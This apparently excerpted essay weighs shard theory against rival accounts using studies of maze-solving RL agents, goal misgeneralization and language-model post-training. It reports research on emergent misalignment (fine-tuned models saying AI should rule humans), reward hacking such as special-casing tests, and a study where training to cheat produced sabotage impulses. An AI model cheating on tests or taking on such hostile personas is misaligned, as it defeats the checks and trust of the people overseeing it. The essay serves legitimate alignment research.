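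Another edit changed the whole layer at once. The researchers recorded the layer's activity with the mouse at its starting square, both with and without cheese in the maze, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector throughout the maze made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese and go toward the corner. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the mouse further toward the top right. Using both edits together produced both effects, as one would expect if the attractions to cheese and corner were at least partly separate. This result is hard to explain if both attractions come from one tangled circuit.

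However, adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it seek the corner less. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the cheese vector stops the network from detecting cheese at a particular spot. This would explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the network already detects the cheese. It would also explain why a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position. In most mazes the edited mouse behaved as though there were no cheese, but in a few it didn't.

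If Grietzer is right, these results fit Millidge's second possibility at least as well as his first. A reader of the team's forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, asked why they called a channel part of the mouse's motivation when it might just encode where the cheese is. Turner replied that a motivation has to consist of simple operations like this one, and that changing where the network locates the cheese is one way of changing what it pursues. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it gives up the distinction that Millidge's test depends on. A stronger answer in the discussion was that different cheese channels seem to encourage the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. If the channels only recorded the cheese's position, there would be no need for several with different effects.

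*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the same network and reports that components near the output push for particular moves, and the mouse goes wherever the combined push is strongest. A commenter thought this was basically the picture that shard theory gives, and the post's author agreed. Yet the same components sometimes push for the move that leads to the cheese and sometimes for the one that leads to the corner. A component that pushes for "left" whenever something attractive lies to the left belongs to neither goal. The network seems to have partly separate ways of detecting the cheese and the corner, which feed into shared machinery.

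### How the forecasts fared

Before releasing any results, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, posted a long list of questions about them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and invited people to predict the answers. Members of his team had recorded their own predictions as they worked, and he promised to publish those in a later review. That review is not among the four posts collected in *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023), so a count of correct and incorrect predictions has to rely on what the team later said it had expected.

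| What the team expected | What it found |
|---|---|
| More than one goal, including the cheese and the corner | Yes, but the behaviour was more complicated than a mixture of those two |
| Cheese fewer steps away attracts the mouse more | Yes |
| Cheese that looks closer attracts it more, at the same number of steps | Weak evidence, and not in every batch |
| A fork nearer the corner makes the mouse more likely to choose cheese | The opposite at first, then no reliable effect |
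| Swapping in cheese channels from a maze with the same cheese position changes little | Broadly yes, but less clearly than Turner expected |

The first mistake in the table arose because the team expected a cheese goal and a corner goal. They initially dismissed mazes in which the mouse went to neither place as exceptions, but later decided that these mazes were evidence that the network's goals were richer than the two they had in mind. Although the team corrected the mistake, it shows how easily someone who expects certain parts can find them.

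The successful predictions do little to distinguish shard theory from its rivals. Any agent that prefers quick rewards will favour cheese that is fewer steps away. On multiple goals, four readers estimated the chance that the network had a single goal it planned for. One said 0.5%, two said 10% and one said 80%. Every reader who estimated the chance that the team would find one sub-policy for cheese and another for the corner said at least 60%, and one said this was obviously what must be happening.

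That reader also expected straight-line distance to matter, which Turner counts as a prediction of shard theory. The reader had talked to the team and admitted that this might have influenced the forecast, but reasoned from the network's design. Each layer computes the value at a point from nearby points in the picture, so a local rule such as "go to the cheese when it is close" is the easiest kind for the network to learn. A network of this design could have learned the same rule by copying a skilled teacher in the same mazes.

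Turner drew a bolder conclusion in the discussion of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. He argued that training doesn't first select the goals that earn the most reward and then choose among them on other grounds, though people often talk as if it does. If it did, the mouse should always go for the cheese. Going to the top-right block earns less reward, because the mouse still has to find the cheese once it gets there. Someone replied by asking whether anybody held the view Turner was rejecting, since it would imply that networks just memorise their training data. The behaviour also needn't be a failure to maximise reward in training. A rule such as "go to the top right, and turn toward any cheese you pass close to" would have earned nearly all the reward available there. It leads to different behaviour from cheese-seeking only in mazes that the network never practised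 on.

All of this evidence comes from a network that somebody else had already trained. It supports at least a modest form of the composition claim, since the mouse's behaviour depends on context and some of its causes can be altered separately. The main experiments did not vary the network's training, so they don't show whether credit assignment made the parts and made them steer toward these things.

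### Changing the history

Langosco and colleagues varied the training history a little. They trained fifteen networks, each with a different region for the cheese, ranging from a single square in the top-right corner to a fifteen-by-fifteen block. Mini and colleagues briefly compared these networks and found that those trained with the two smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right block, while all the others did at least sometimes.

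So changing where reward occurred changed what the trained networks pursued, as the formation claim requires. With the two smallest regions, both the cheese and the corner accompanied every reward, but only the corner became a goal. This seems to conflict with the prediction of many proxies, but Udell's condition about additional reward can explain it. If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse that already goes to the corner gains no additional reward by also looking for cheese.

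The learning rule from Mia's example gives a possible mechanism, since rewarding an act changes the weights little once the act is nearly certain. Suppose a network learns to head for the corner with a probability of 0.95 before any of its circuits can recognise cheese. Each further reward then adds only 0.05 to the weight on cheese, compared with 0.5 if the network had been able to recognise cheese from the beginning. Leo responded to both of his cues because both were present from the start. A proxy that is learned first can get nearly all the credit, even though nothing in the rule suppresses the other.

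If a simple version of the formation claim is right, the corner should matter less in the remaining thirteen networks as the rewarded region grows, but it doesn't clearly do so. In all thirteen, the mouse was less likely to go for cheese far from the corner, and the estimated effect was stronger for the network with a fifteen-by-fifteen region than for the one with a five-by-five region. Each estimate comes from about 550 mazes, and the team warns against relying on its magnitude. Shard theory could still have been used to make a quantitative prediction about this comparison in advance, but apparently nobody made one.

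Another of Langosco's environments rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which needed a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key was always worthwhile. In new levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents kept collecting keys they could never use, even though they had never been rewarded for having a key. This is a good example of a means turning into an end, as Pope and Turner would expect, because credit goes to whatever led up to the reward. But an agent that had learned by copying a good player in the training levels would have seen that player pick up every key, and might well hoard them too.

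Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek found that the same rewards can also lead to different goals. In 2023 they trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. They then offered the agents a choice between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape. The agents tended to choose by colour. The researchers traced this to the agents detecting the goal through just one of the image's colour channels. When they repeated the training with only the random seed changed, the preference could change.

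This result causes two problems for Udell. First, colour and shape predicted reward equally well, but the agents relied mainly on one narrow cue rather than on all the available ones. Second, if chance can determine the outcome, nobody can infer a learner's aims from its reward schedule alone. Turner has always said that the network's starting state also matters, so the result doesn't refute the formation claim, but forecasts would have to be odds across many training runs.

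A newer study changed the method of training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares agents trained to do well on average with agents trained to keep their largest regret small. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got there. Imagine that the cheese is in the corner in 99 levels out of 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets

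0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9

on average, so there is almost nothing to gain by learning better. Its regret in the odd level is 10, the worst possible, and a method that looks for high regret will keep sending it back there. The study proves that training for average reward can leave an agent with the wrong goal even when it nearly achieves its objective, while training for the smallest worst-case regret cannot. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods did resist the problem better, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

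The result supports the view that the details of training determine which goal an agent ends up with. It doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because a method that selects unusual levels also gives the agent more practice in them, which would also help a network that generalised purely by similarity.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to edit the goals of an already trained agent, rather than a study of how goals form. The aim was to find a general ability to reason toward goals and point it at a new one. *Searching for Goals*, which evidently covers the same project, reports no sign of such long-range reasoning. The agent instead had reflexes tied to particular goals, and edits could partly redirect them. This is close to what Pope and Turner expect of the simplest shards, though the evidence again comes from an agent that had already been trained.

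In 2024 Garrett Baker proposed the missing kind of study in *What and Why: Developmental Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers would track a network's internal changes throughout training and look for when new structure appears, instead of taking the network apart at the end. His essay reports no results. Until someone runs such a study on an agent with several rewarded aims, there will be little direct evidence about how the aims arise.

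### A planner that nobody programmed

Reinforcement can produce more than reflexes. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind used reinforcement alone to train a network to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The researchers gave the network no search procedure or model of the game, but they designed it to go over its own calculations several times before each move. It played well, and it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was using the time to plan.

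In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied the internal activity of a network of this type. For each square of the board, they could read from this activity whether the network was going to push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together these readings formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they changed when they ran into an obstacle. When the researchers edited a route, the network usually followed the edited version.

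Another group, led by Mohammad Taufeeque, noticed in 2024 that such a network sometimes walks the player in circles near the beginning of a level, even though each step slightly reduces its reward. Most of the circling disappeared when the researchers gave the network time to compute before it had to move. It had apparently learned to give up a little reward for the chance to work out a better plan.

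This resembles one planner more than a set of competing habits. It does not refute shard theory, however, because every reward in Sokoban concerns getting the boxes onto the targets, so there was no second aim for a second shard to pursue. Pope and Turner also expect planning to develop eventually. The case does show that a network trained without a built-in planner need not consist of shallow, reward-strengthened responses. Researchers could next train a similar network on a game with two unrelated kinds of reward and check whether it develops two planners, or one planner that takes its targets from two sources.

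### Separate needs, separate networks

In a 2023 *PNAS* study, Zack Dulberg and colleagues compared two types of agent in a small grid world. Both had to keep several internal supplies, comparable to food and water, close to a set level. The first type had a single network that learned from the agent's total success. The second had a separate network for each need, and each network learned only from how well the agent was meeting that need. This second type chose its moves by adding up the values that its networks assigned to each option.

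For example, the hunger network might assign a value of 3 to a step left and 1 to a step right, while the thirst network assigns them 0 and 4. The totals are 3 for left and 5 for right, so the agent goes right. If the agent gets hungrier and the hunger network's values triple to 9 and 3, the totals become 9 and 7, and it goes left. These values have definite sizes and a definite rule for combining them, unlike the bids in shard theory.

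The agents with separate networks learned faster and coped better when the world changed or the number of needs grew. This is partly because an unmet need takes control and leads the agent to places it would otherwise have avoided, where its other networks learn something new. The agent therefore explores without needing added random moves.

Dulberg and colleagues built these agents with separate parts and gave each part its own reward, so the study doesn't show whether reinforcement would have divided a single network in the same way. It does suggest why such a division might be useful, but training doesn't always produce a structure that would be useful. The single networks in the experiment had the same needs to meet and the same incentive to divide, but they performed worse than the agents with built-in parts. It would be easy and informative to look inside the single networks for separate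 hunger and thirst circuits.

### An experiment on formation

A direct test would keep the learner's experience the same and change only the reward. Researchers could record many maze runs in which a mouse comes to a fork and goes to cheese half the time and to a star the other half. They would train many networks on the same recordings, from the same starting weights. One group would get a reward of 10 for cheese and 1 for the star, and a second group would get the opposite. A third would learn to copy the recorded moves.

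For a policy gradient learner that trains only on these recordings, the arithmetic is simple. Its reward-weighted training pushes the chance of choosing cheese in the first group toward

10 / (10 + 1) = 0.91

and in the second group toward 0.09. The copiers should end up near 0.50. As in the biscuit experiment, similarity alone gives no reason for the groups to differ. But this much follows from the learning rule itself, so getting these numbers would mainly confirm that the experimenters had programmed it correctly.

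A proper test would require looking inside the network. The researchers would need to define a cheese circuit in advance, perhaps as a set of connections whose removal cuts visits to cheese by at least half while leaving visits to the star and general maze-solving almost unchanged. Removing the circuit should have the same effect in mazes unlike those used to find it, and should remove the mouse's interest in cheese without removing its ability to see cheese. Otherwise the result would be as ambiguous as the cheese vector. If the network is one tangled circuit, the researchers won't find such a set of connections, however strongly the mouse prefers cheese.

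Experimenters should save copies of each network throughout training and, in some runs, stop rewarding cheese halfway through. If reinforcement forms the parts, as shard theory claims, the cheese circuit should grow while the reward continues and stop growing, or weaken, once it ends. In other runs, they could always put the cheese beside a lamp at first and later separate the two. A defender of the theory would have to predict whether the mouse will follow the cheese, the lamp or both, based on which features the network already responds to early in training. Given the experiments on colour and shape, the prediction should cover hundreds of random seeds.

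The hardest control for shard theory to pass would be to train a fresh network, without reward, to imitate a reward-trained network's moves in the same mazes. If the imitator lacks the separate circuits, or chooses differently in new mazes, then learning from reward had an effect that the behaviour alone does not explain. If it develops the same circuits and makes the same choices, then reward mattered only because it produced the behaviour, and any other way of teaching that behaviour would have built the same parts.

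## Whether reinforcement creates values in language models or selects among ones learned from text

The maze networks started with random connections, so anything the mouse pursued had to come from its training in mazes. Language models begin reinforcement learning only after pre-training, in which developers train them to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. That text is full of people who want things. By the end of pre-training, a model can continue a sermon, a ransom note or a quarrel between neighbours, and to do it well the model has to represent what the writer wants. Rewarding honest answers may then build an honest part, or it may only make the model more likely to write like the honest people it has already learned to imitate.

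Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and gets reward for some of them. Most of the relevant experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward, so they test shard theory only indirectly.

### The Assistant as a character

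The fullest statement of the selection account is *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They don't claim the account is original. They use "persona" for any character a model has learned to simulate. In one of their examples, a pre-trained model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To write a plausible next sentence, the model has to represent what Linda and David each want. The researchers argue that when someone uses a chatbot, the model is still writing lines for a character, called the Assistant.

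The version on LessWrong, *The persona selection model*, describes this in terms of probability. Pre-training leaves the model with many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then counts as evidence, raising the probability of hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that response and lowering the probability of the others. Post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, so the earlier part of a conversation can change which one appears.

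Suppose a model begins with three hypotheses about what kind of programmer the Assistant is, and training then shows the Assistant leaving an unrequested security hole in some code. The update multiplies each hypothesis's share by the chance that such a programmer would do this, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The numbers are invented.

| | Careful programmer | Careless programmer | Malicious programmer |
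|---|---|---|---|
| Share before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Chance of leaving the hole | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| Share after one example | 28% | 56% | 16% |
| After two | 1% | 58% | 40% |
| After three | Under 1% | 37% | 63% |

By the third example, the model mostly treats the Assistant as malicious, and a malicious character may do harm in conversations unrelated to code.

A shard theorist would say that if reward follows insecure code, credit assignment strengthens the computations that produced the code. The simplest prediction is that the model will habitually write insecure code when someone asks for code. Nobody rewarded hostility toward people, so there is no obvious reason for the model to become hostile.

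A defender could add that the model's representation of malicious people may have been active while it wrote the code, in which case this representation would also receive credit, as Leo's prediction of reward did. The two accounts then predict much the same behaviour, but the defender has given up part of the formation claim, because the malicious part came from text and training only strengthened it.

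### Insecure code and old names for birds

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises in which the response contains a security flaw and doesn't mention it. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding, for instance that AI should rule over humans. It did so about a fifth of the time on eight selected questions and less often on a wider set. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, mostly disappeared when the user in each exercise asked for the flawed code for teaching purposes.

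Marks and colleagues explain the result by asking what sort of character would slip flaws into someone's code, and they explain another experiment, from Betley's group, in the same way. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of American states as 38. Nothing in that training data concerned the number of states, so the connection must come from the text the model was trained on earlier, in which people who used those names lived when there were fewer states.

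One commenter on *The persona selection model* thought its supporters could have explained the opposite result just as well. If fine-tuning on insecure code had left the model friendly, the commenter said, supporters would have pointed out that most people who write insecure code are badly taught and mean no harm. This objection has some force in the example above. If careless programmers left such security holes as often as malicious ones, a careless author would stay nine times as likely as a malicious one, however many examples the model saw.

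Marks answered that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. He estimated that about a sixth of them insert an unrequested command that gives every user of the computer full access to a file. He also said that the account only requires malicious behaviour to become more common, so a rise from 1% to 10% would be enough. The commenter admitted that the bird names were hard to explain away but still wanted predictions written down before the results. That's a fair demand, and the sunflower story gave reason to make the same one of shard theory.

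A strict version of the account also has trouble explaining why the fine-tuned models answer most questions normally, since thousands of examples ought to settle which character they adopt. A programmer who writes insecure code but is otherwise decent would fit all the evidence. How far the effects of training spread should therefore depend on how improbable this character was under the model before fine-tuning. Nobody has measured that for insecure code, so the account explains why there was some spread but doesn't predict how much.

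### Looking for the persona before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning selects a persona that already exists, researchers should be able to find that persona in the model before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for one in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on the activity of the pre-trained model, before any post-training.

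The feature that best steered the original model toward misalignment was one the OpenAI team named the "toxic persona" feature. In the pre-training text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on requests that try to get round a model's safety training by having it play a different character. According to Marks and colleagues, the feature becomes more active in models with emergent misalignment, and researchers can strengthen or weaken the bad behaviour by adding or removing the feature. The OpenAI team also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, so the effect doesn't require examples to copy.

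Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Pushing the activity along one of these "persona vectors" brings out the trait. The activity also shifts along these vectors when researchers change the model's instructions or its training data. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that training selects a character much as a prompt does. They also cite work on an "Assistant axis", a direction that tracks how much a model behaves like an assistant. The axis exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

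Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the OpenAI result to four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They compared each model before and after fine-tuning on misaligned data, and found that fine-tuning had amplified features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and suppressed features related to safety and to being an assistant. By strengthening single features, they got misaligned responses from well-behaved models up to 62% of the time, and they could also bring misaligned models nearly back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that mattered and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

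These studies are good evidence that fine-tuning reuses what pre-training built, but weaker evidence that it builds nothing new. A sparse autoencoder trained on the earlier model can describe later activity only in terms of the earlier features, so it is poorly suited to finding new ones. Marks and colleagues raise a related worry, that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones. Finding villains in the documents that match a feature also doesn't prove that those documents produced it. Retraining the model without those documents would be a better test, though an expensive one.

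Some features appear only after post-training. In one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, they made up less than 1% of the total. They often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions, which developers train assistants to handle in particular ways. A small share of the features could still greatly affect how an assistant behaves, so the low percentage doesn't show that reinforcement creates nothing important.

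### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Developers sometimes reward this by accident, so it is a natural place to look for values that reinforcement has produced.

Some of the clearest numbers again come from supervised fine-tuning. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a model to exploit scoring flaws in tasks where this did little harm raised its rate of successful exploits from 28% to 78% in tasks where the harm would be serious. Fine-tuning on tasks with no oversight raised the rate of successful hacks from 23% to 50% in tasks where hacking required evading oversight. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which could explain much of this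 generalisation. GPT-4.1 generalised the behaviour more than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

Anthropic's November 2025 study is the most relevant to reinforcement learning itself. *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, persona-garden-patch's notes on the theory, summarises the study's finding that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also produced desires for world domination and impulses to sabotage. The selection account explains this the same way it explains the insecure-code result, by treating cheating as evidence of a dishonest character. On a simple reading of the formation claim, reward for cheating on code should have produced only a part that cheats on code.

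EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Its paper *Investigating reward hacking* reports that producing reward hacking by reinforcement learning was harder than expected. Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly unless the instructions told them to look for hacks. In supervised fine-tuning, GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to new problems much more readily than the Qwen models did.

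Both theories are compatible with a difference between model families. A shard theorist would say that different computations were active during the training, and Marks and colleagues could say that the two families had learned to associate cheating on tests with different kinds of people. Neither side predicted which family would generalise more.

### Asking for the trait in advance

The selection account implies that a response should teach the model less about the Assistant's character if somebody asked for that response. Researchers can test this by keeping the training responses the same and changing only the instruction before them. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to show the unwanted trait, train as usual, and remove the instruction before testing.

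In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested two harmless habits by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model carries both habits into other conversations. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

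They then trained models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking, and a new one contained only unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. For all three, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the broad misalignment that appeared later. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

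Two controls suggest that the instruction protected the model because it described the behaviour, not merely because removing it made the test less like the training. Tan and colleagues also trained models on insecure code with either a placebo instruction that mentioned writing code but not the flaws, or a meaningless string of characters. They removed both before testing, but neither protected the model.

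Tan and colleagues suggest that a suitable instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. The rule Mia followed works the same way, since copying a response changes the weights little if the response was already likely. Marks and colleagues describe the effect in terms of character, and compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches him to act and not to bully. All three programmers in the example would write insecure code on request, so seeing the Assistant do so when asked would hardly change their shares.

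Another experiment shows that the instruction works because of what the model has already learned. Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Beginning each example with "You are Bob" limited the spread of Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish outright. "You are Alice" was less effective at limiting the spread of capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

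In the insecure-code setting, inoculation works better with instructions that mention malice than with ones that only mention being evil. The trait can also come back. An inoculated model became broadly misaligned when given a short instruction about the security of its code, even though the instruction didn't mention malice. Training had apparently tied the trait to certain contexts without removing it.

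All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and Tan and colleagues leave open whether the method works for reinforcement learning. But they cite a study by Ariana Azarbal and others, including Turner, in which similar changes to instructions reduced the exploitation of loopholes in reinforcement learning.

### Honest answers, suspicious reasoning

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, did something close to the reverse of inoculation. They asked the model for a bad trait when it wrote its responses, then removed the request before training on them. They also discarded every response in which the model did the bad thing.

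They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass that test only by treating its input as a special case. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to use special cases, and it cheated 28% of the time. They kept only the honest solutions, removing two or three cheats that an automated judge had missed, which left 146 examples.

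They then fine-tuned the model on these examples in two ways. Training with the original instruction made the model cheat less than before on new problems of the same kind. Training without the instruction made it cheat significantly more, even though every example ended in honest code.

The likely cause is the model's reasoning before its code. This reasoning mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified an incorrect test in 20%. In some examples, the model considered working around the incorrect test before writing a correct program. With the instruction removed, the model was learning to think about tests this way without being told to.

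| Experiment | Instruction while the responses were written | Instruction during training | Effect when nothing asks for the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | Doesn't ask for the trait | Asks for it | Less of the trait than after ordinary training |
| Perfect labels, ordinary training | Asks for cheating | Asks for cheating | Less cheating than before |
| Perfect labels, instruction removed | Asks for cheating | Doesn't ask for it | More cheating than before, in GPT-4o-mini |

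Turner called the result a win for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He had suggested beforehand that perfect labels might still lead to bad generalisation, though he admits his prediction was less precise than the finding. Others in the discussion thought he was claiming too much. One pointed out that people had worried about systems getting high reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022. Another thought that many people would have given the result a reasonable probability if told the set-up, but that devising the experiment was the hard part and Turner's idea deserved credit for it.

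A more damaging objection is that the reasoning was part of what the model learned to copy. A model trained to write about passing tests would be expected to write more about passing tests, and to write code that follows its reasoning. The formation claim is about computations inside the network, and a commenter noted that training favours the easiest way to produce the text. That may not be the computation that originally produced it.

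Several details limit the result. The examples came from GPT-4o-mini, and when the researchers trained other models on them without the instruction, cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. Every model still cheated more than it would have with the instruction left in. One reader suspected that the filter had mostly kept problems on which cheating was awkward, so the model could do no more than talk about it. The researchers replied that they had sampled ten responses to each problem, so they could often find an honest one even where cheating was common. They have seen the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think it explains why leading models cheat today.

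These two experiments are still the closest anyone has come to testing whether what was active during training matters. As with Mia and Leo, training strengthens the same behaviour while different things are active, and the lasting effect differs. Neither the mere claim that a mind has many parts nor a theory in which only outcomes matter gives any reason to expect this.

Neither experiment varied a reward, though. Copying an example has the same effect on Mia's weights as a reward of 1, so something similar probably happens in reinforcement learning. But in reinforcement learning, a model is normally rewarded for reasoning it produced under the same instruction, so there is no switch like the one in the perfect-labels experiment. Both results also fit the selection account, since the kind of person who keeps wondering how to get around a test will sometimes get around it.

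One variation readers proposed could separate the effect of imitating the reasoning text from the effect of the reasoning itself. Researchers could leave the suspicious reasoning in the model's context but train it only on the honest code that follows. The reasoning would then be active during training, but the model wouldn't be trained to imitate it. If cheating still rose, Turner's claim about internal computations would have much better support. If it didn't, the original result would look like ordinary copying. Azarbal agreed that training on the answers alone would also be valuable. Neither variation seems to have been run.

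### Whether broad change counts against context-bound parts

The finding that a few thousand coding exercises change a model's views on world government is evidence against one version of shard theory, in which training in a narrow setting builds a part for that setting. The result of training on unpopular tastes is especially hard for this version to explain, because nothing in those tastes was harmful. Marks and colleagues could explain it by saying that a model associates perverse tastes with a hostile character, but that explanation would also come after the fact.

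Narrow training can also produce narrow behaviour. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 requests that contained a special string and were answered with insecure code, and 6,000 that lacked the string and were answered with secure code. The model then gave misaligned answers when the string was present and normal ones otherwise. Betley's group trained a model to talk like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the murderous Terminator of that film. So a model can tie a trait to a context if either its fine-tuning data or the text it learned from earlier links the trait to that context and not to others.

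The toxic persona feature is active in some contexts and inactive in others, which is all the composition claim requires. But emergent misalignment shows that the parts can be broader than the situations in which training strengthened them. A shard theorist can accept this by saying that the model uses the same computation in many situations, so strengthening it in one strengthens it in the others. Predicting where the effects of training will spread then requires knowing what activates the model's existing parts, and a language model learns most of these parts from text.

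Marks and colleagues describe a preference that extends beyond the Assistant's lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between a sum about dice (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). Asked to continue the message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. In many variants of the test, the pre-trained version gave each side about 50%. Post-training had therefore changed what the model wrote when continuing a user's message, a situation in which it had presumably had little or no training.

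The effect may occur because the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters, or because the model as a whole has acquired preferences. Either way, it appears well outside the conversations in which developers reinforced it.

### What text can do alone, and what reward might add

Language models can acquire some dispositions without reward or demonstrations. Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of this. In a 2026 study that Marks and colleagues cite, adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

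The strict formation claim, that reinforcement creates every part, is therefore false for language models, and it seems to be false for Robinson and Berridge's rats too. Reinforcement may still create some values that text did not supply.

A commenter's example suggests a test of the selection account. Suppose a model reads many documents about John, an AI assistant who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach, and its developers then train it to like the beach. On the selection account, it should also become fonder of football, because it has become more like John. If another model reads about Sam, who likes the beach and basketball, the same training should make it fonder of basketball. On the strict formation claim, there is no reason to expect the two models to differ, since nobody rewarded either for an opinion about sport.

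The opposite test would be to reward a combination of traits that no character in the text has. If post-training only selects, the combination should be hard to learn, or the model should switch between familiar characters instead of combining them. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers train to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a liar, or whenever those Olympics come up, it might switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, no character would be lying, but the model as a whole would be deceptive. Reinforcement would have created the switch, even if both characters came from the text. A switch that responds to certain situations because it was rewarded in them is much like a simple shard.

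Reinforcement can create abilities from scratch in other neural networks. Programs that started with random connections became superhuman at chess and Go without seeing a human game. For language models, the evidence is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn new kinds of encryption that were rare in their pre-training text, and another in which small models seemed to acquire new chess skills. They also accept that post-training teaches the Assistant to use software tools in a format that no character in the text knew. A commenter asked why post-training couldn't also teach new propensities if it can teach new abilities. The account by Marks and colleagues doesn't rule this out, and without a principled difference between the two, almost anything that training does could be called "selection".

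Most of this evidence also comes from fairly light training, while developers now use much more reinforcement learning. Another commenter, drawing on the scenario *AI 2027*, expects heavy reinforcement to start with the Assistant and distort it until it resembles no one in the pre-training text. Marks compared this to evolution turning one ancestral forelimb into wings and flippers, and the commenter agreed. On this view, text supplies the first version of a model's values and reinforcement gradually changes them into something else. Marks and colleagues think this could happen, but write that they hadn't noticed their account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

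## Whether many parts give way to one goal, or to the pursuit of reward

Some critics accept most of what Pope and Turner say about babies and maze networks but expect it to stop being true once a system understands its own training. One of them called shard theory a better theory of animals than of adult people. These critics expect that a capable learner will either come to pursue reward itself or have its many parts combine into a single goal. If either happens, the formation claim describes an early stage of learning and may be of little use for understanding the most capable systems.

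### Why broad training might favour the pursuit of reward

Chan argued for the first change in his December 2022 essay comparing shard theory with its rivals. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns more reward in training. In a single maze, many things correlate with reward, such as cheese, a corner or the colour red. Across thousands of different tasks, hardly anything does so every time, and a learner that pursues an imperfect proxy will sometimes lose reward. Chan therefore expected broad training to replace such proxies with strategies that represent reward and pursue it directly.

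Suppose a learner might pursue any of a hundred proxies, and each has a 90% chance of coinciding with reward in any new kind of task. After ten kinds of task, about 35 proxies will still have a perfect record, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35. After fifty, the expected number is about 0.5, so there may well be none left. A learner that works out what earns reward in each task, and does that, keeps a perfect record.

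Chan accepted that agents don't always pursue reward. Borrowing from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, he compared the idea that agents pursue reward to Newtonian mechanics, which is wrong in some important cases but good enough for most purposes.

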